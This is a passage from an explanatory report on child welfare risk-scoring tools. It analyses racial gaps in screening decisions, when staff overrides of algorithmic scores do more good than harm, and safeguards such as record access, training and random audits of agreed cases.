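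The reduction from 17.9 to 7.1 points is the difference between a hypothetical automated system and what staff actually did, not a change over time. In the corrected data, the gap in staff decisions barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after it. The automated rule also appears to have investigated every child in the model's high-risk category, 58% of the total, whereas staff investigated about half of the Black children and 43% of the white children. Part of the larger gap under automation may therefore come from investigating more families. De-Arteaga and colleagues held the number of investigations constant in their reanalysis and still found a smaller gap under staff decisions, which makes the general finding more convincing.

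### When overrides do more good than harm

An agency that counts overrides learns how often staff disagree with the score, but not whether they improve on it. Suppose staff override 100 scores. In 40 cases the score's recommendation was wrong and they correct it, and in 60 it was right and they replace it with a mistake. If *c* is the value of correcting one error and *m* is the harm from introducing one, the overrides help only when:

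40 × *c* > 60 × *m*, or *c* > 1.5 × *m*

If all errors matter equally, these overrides leave the agency 20 mistakes worse off than if it had followed the score. They may still be worthwhile, depending on which way staff overrode the score.

Suppose all 100 overrides sent low-scoring families for investigation. The agency would reach 40 children who needed help but make 60 needless visits. Most people would accept that, since they would consider finding a child in danger more than 1.5 times as important as avoiding a needless visit. Now suppose all 100 overrides closed high-scoring referrals. The agency would spare 40 families a needless visit but leave 60 children without an investigation they needed. It could defend those overrides only if it considered a needless visit more than 1.5 times as bad as missing a child in danger.

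The required ratio changes quickly with the share of overrides that correct an error. If only 20 of the 100 do, each correction must matter more than four times as much as each new error for the overrides to help overall. If 60 do, the ratio falls to about 0.67, so the overrides help even when a correction matters somewhat less than a new error.

Agencies can't easily put their own figures into this calculation, because they seldom learn whether closing a high-scoring referral was a mistake. A report that gives only the total number of overrides also doesn't show how many went in each direction.

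### Safeguards already in use

Several safeguards were in place where staff appeared to use scores well, but no field trial seems to have compared screeners with and without a given safeguard.

*Access to original records* has the best indirect support. Allegheny's staff could consult the correct records while the software showed wrong scores, and Colorado's teams could look up nearly everything the model used. Those teams also had the caller's account, which the model lacked. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of the model may help, because workers then know what they can contribute. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and algorithms are more likely to improve on each other when the people have more expertise in the task. But both groups in the trial had the same access to records, so its results can't be used to measure how much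 that access mattered.

This argument gives developers a difficult choice about whether a model should use the current allegation. Using it may improve predictions of placement, but a screener who relies on the same allegation then has less independent information to challenge the score with.

*Team discussion* has weaker support. Grimon and Mills found signs that the tool reduced inequality more in larger teams, but the agency had not assigned workers to teams at random. They could not tell whether larger teams protected children better, and no one in the trial decided alone. Discussion also takes a lot of staff time. If five people spend 12 minutes on each referral, each decision uses an hour of their combined time. At Allegheny's rate of more than 80 decisions a day, that would occupy at least ten people full time.

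If screeners record a judgement before they see the score, reviewers can later check whether the score changed their minds. Allegheny's staff must rate risk and safety before seeing the score, but the county does not appear to require a provisional decision to investigate or close. A record of that decision would show more directly how often the score changes it, and in which direction.

Staff who commit to a decision before seeing the risk score may defend that decision instead of reconsidering it. Teams in the larger Colorado trial heard the caller's account, opened the score and then discussed the family. Douglas County's teams discussed the family before opening the score, and it rarely changed their minds. The counties differed in other ways, so the order may not be the cause. An agency could test this by randomly varying when the score appears.

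*Training in the model's limits* preceded the Colorado trial. Workers studied examples in which the score should not settle the decision. In one, a report clearly alleged sexual abuse of a child with no history, and the agency had to investigate despite a low score. In another, the family had a long history but the new report did not describe abuse or neglect under state law. When the trial ended, supervisors still correctly described the tool as a summary of history, not of every future danger. The training may have helped, but every team received it, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the score. The examples also taught workers what the model leaves out, not how to recognise a miscalculated score.

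*Easier overrides* might help staff who go along with a mandatory flag because rejecting it takes too much effort. Allegheny already makes some overrides easier than others. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a referral under the high-risk protocol, but not to investigate one under the low-risk protocol (Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2023 draft). This makes sense if missing a child is worse than a needless visit.

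The tool's effects are concentrated among high-scoring referrals, which suggests that the default and the approval rule influence decisions. No study has varied the effort that an override requires, and a simpler form would probably increase mistaken overrides as well as corrective ones. If only 40 of every 100 additional overrides were corrective, making overrides easier would add more errors than it fixed. An agency would do better to shorten the form but still ask for a specific reason, such as a wrong identity or an adult who has left the home, and then check whether that reason was true.

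### Automatic checks and random audits

Automatic input checks and random audits of cases where the screener agreed with the score are proposals, and there appears to be no published test of either at a hotline. The case for automatic checks is still strong, because software can find some errors much more easily than a screener can during a call.

Software could recalculate each day's scores overnight from the completed records and list the referrals whose score had moved by more than a few points or whose flag had changed. Staff could reopen those decisions the next morning. The reanalysis of Allegheny's fault found 1,958 missing flags over about 17 months, or about 115 a month. The fault lasted two and a half years, but a nightly check would probably have exposed the pattern within days.

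The software could also warn screeners during the call when an input looks implausible, such as zero past referrals for a family with an investigation on file. These checks would produce some false alarms and could not detect mistakes in the records themselves. Showing how many records are behind each score would at least let screeners see when a file is almost empty.

Agencies tend to examine overrides, complaints and deaths, so they rarely look at cases in which the screener's decision matched the score. An agency could audit a random sample of these cases each month, including closed referrals with low scores. The reviewers, who wouldn't see the score or the original decision, could check the score's inputs, call the person who made the report, and contact agencies in places where the family used to live.

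The sample would have to be large enough to find uncommon mistakes. If 2% of agreed closures were wrong and reviewers recognised every error, the chance of finding none would be:

100 cases: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

300 cases: 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

Reviewers who work only from files will miss some errors, so the real chance of finding nothing would be higher. Visiting a random sample of the families that staff had decided to leave alone would give better evidence, but it would impose investigations on them and may be unlawful. In the Colorado trial county, for example, staff need evidence other than the score before they can investigate. An agency could instead offer voluntary visits, although families who refuse may differ from those who accept.
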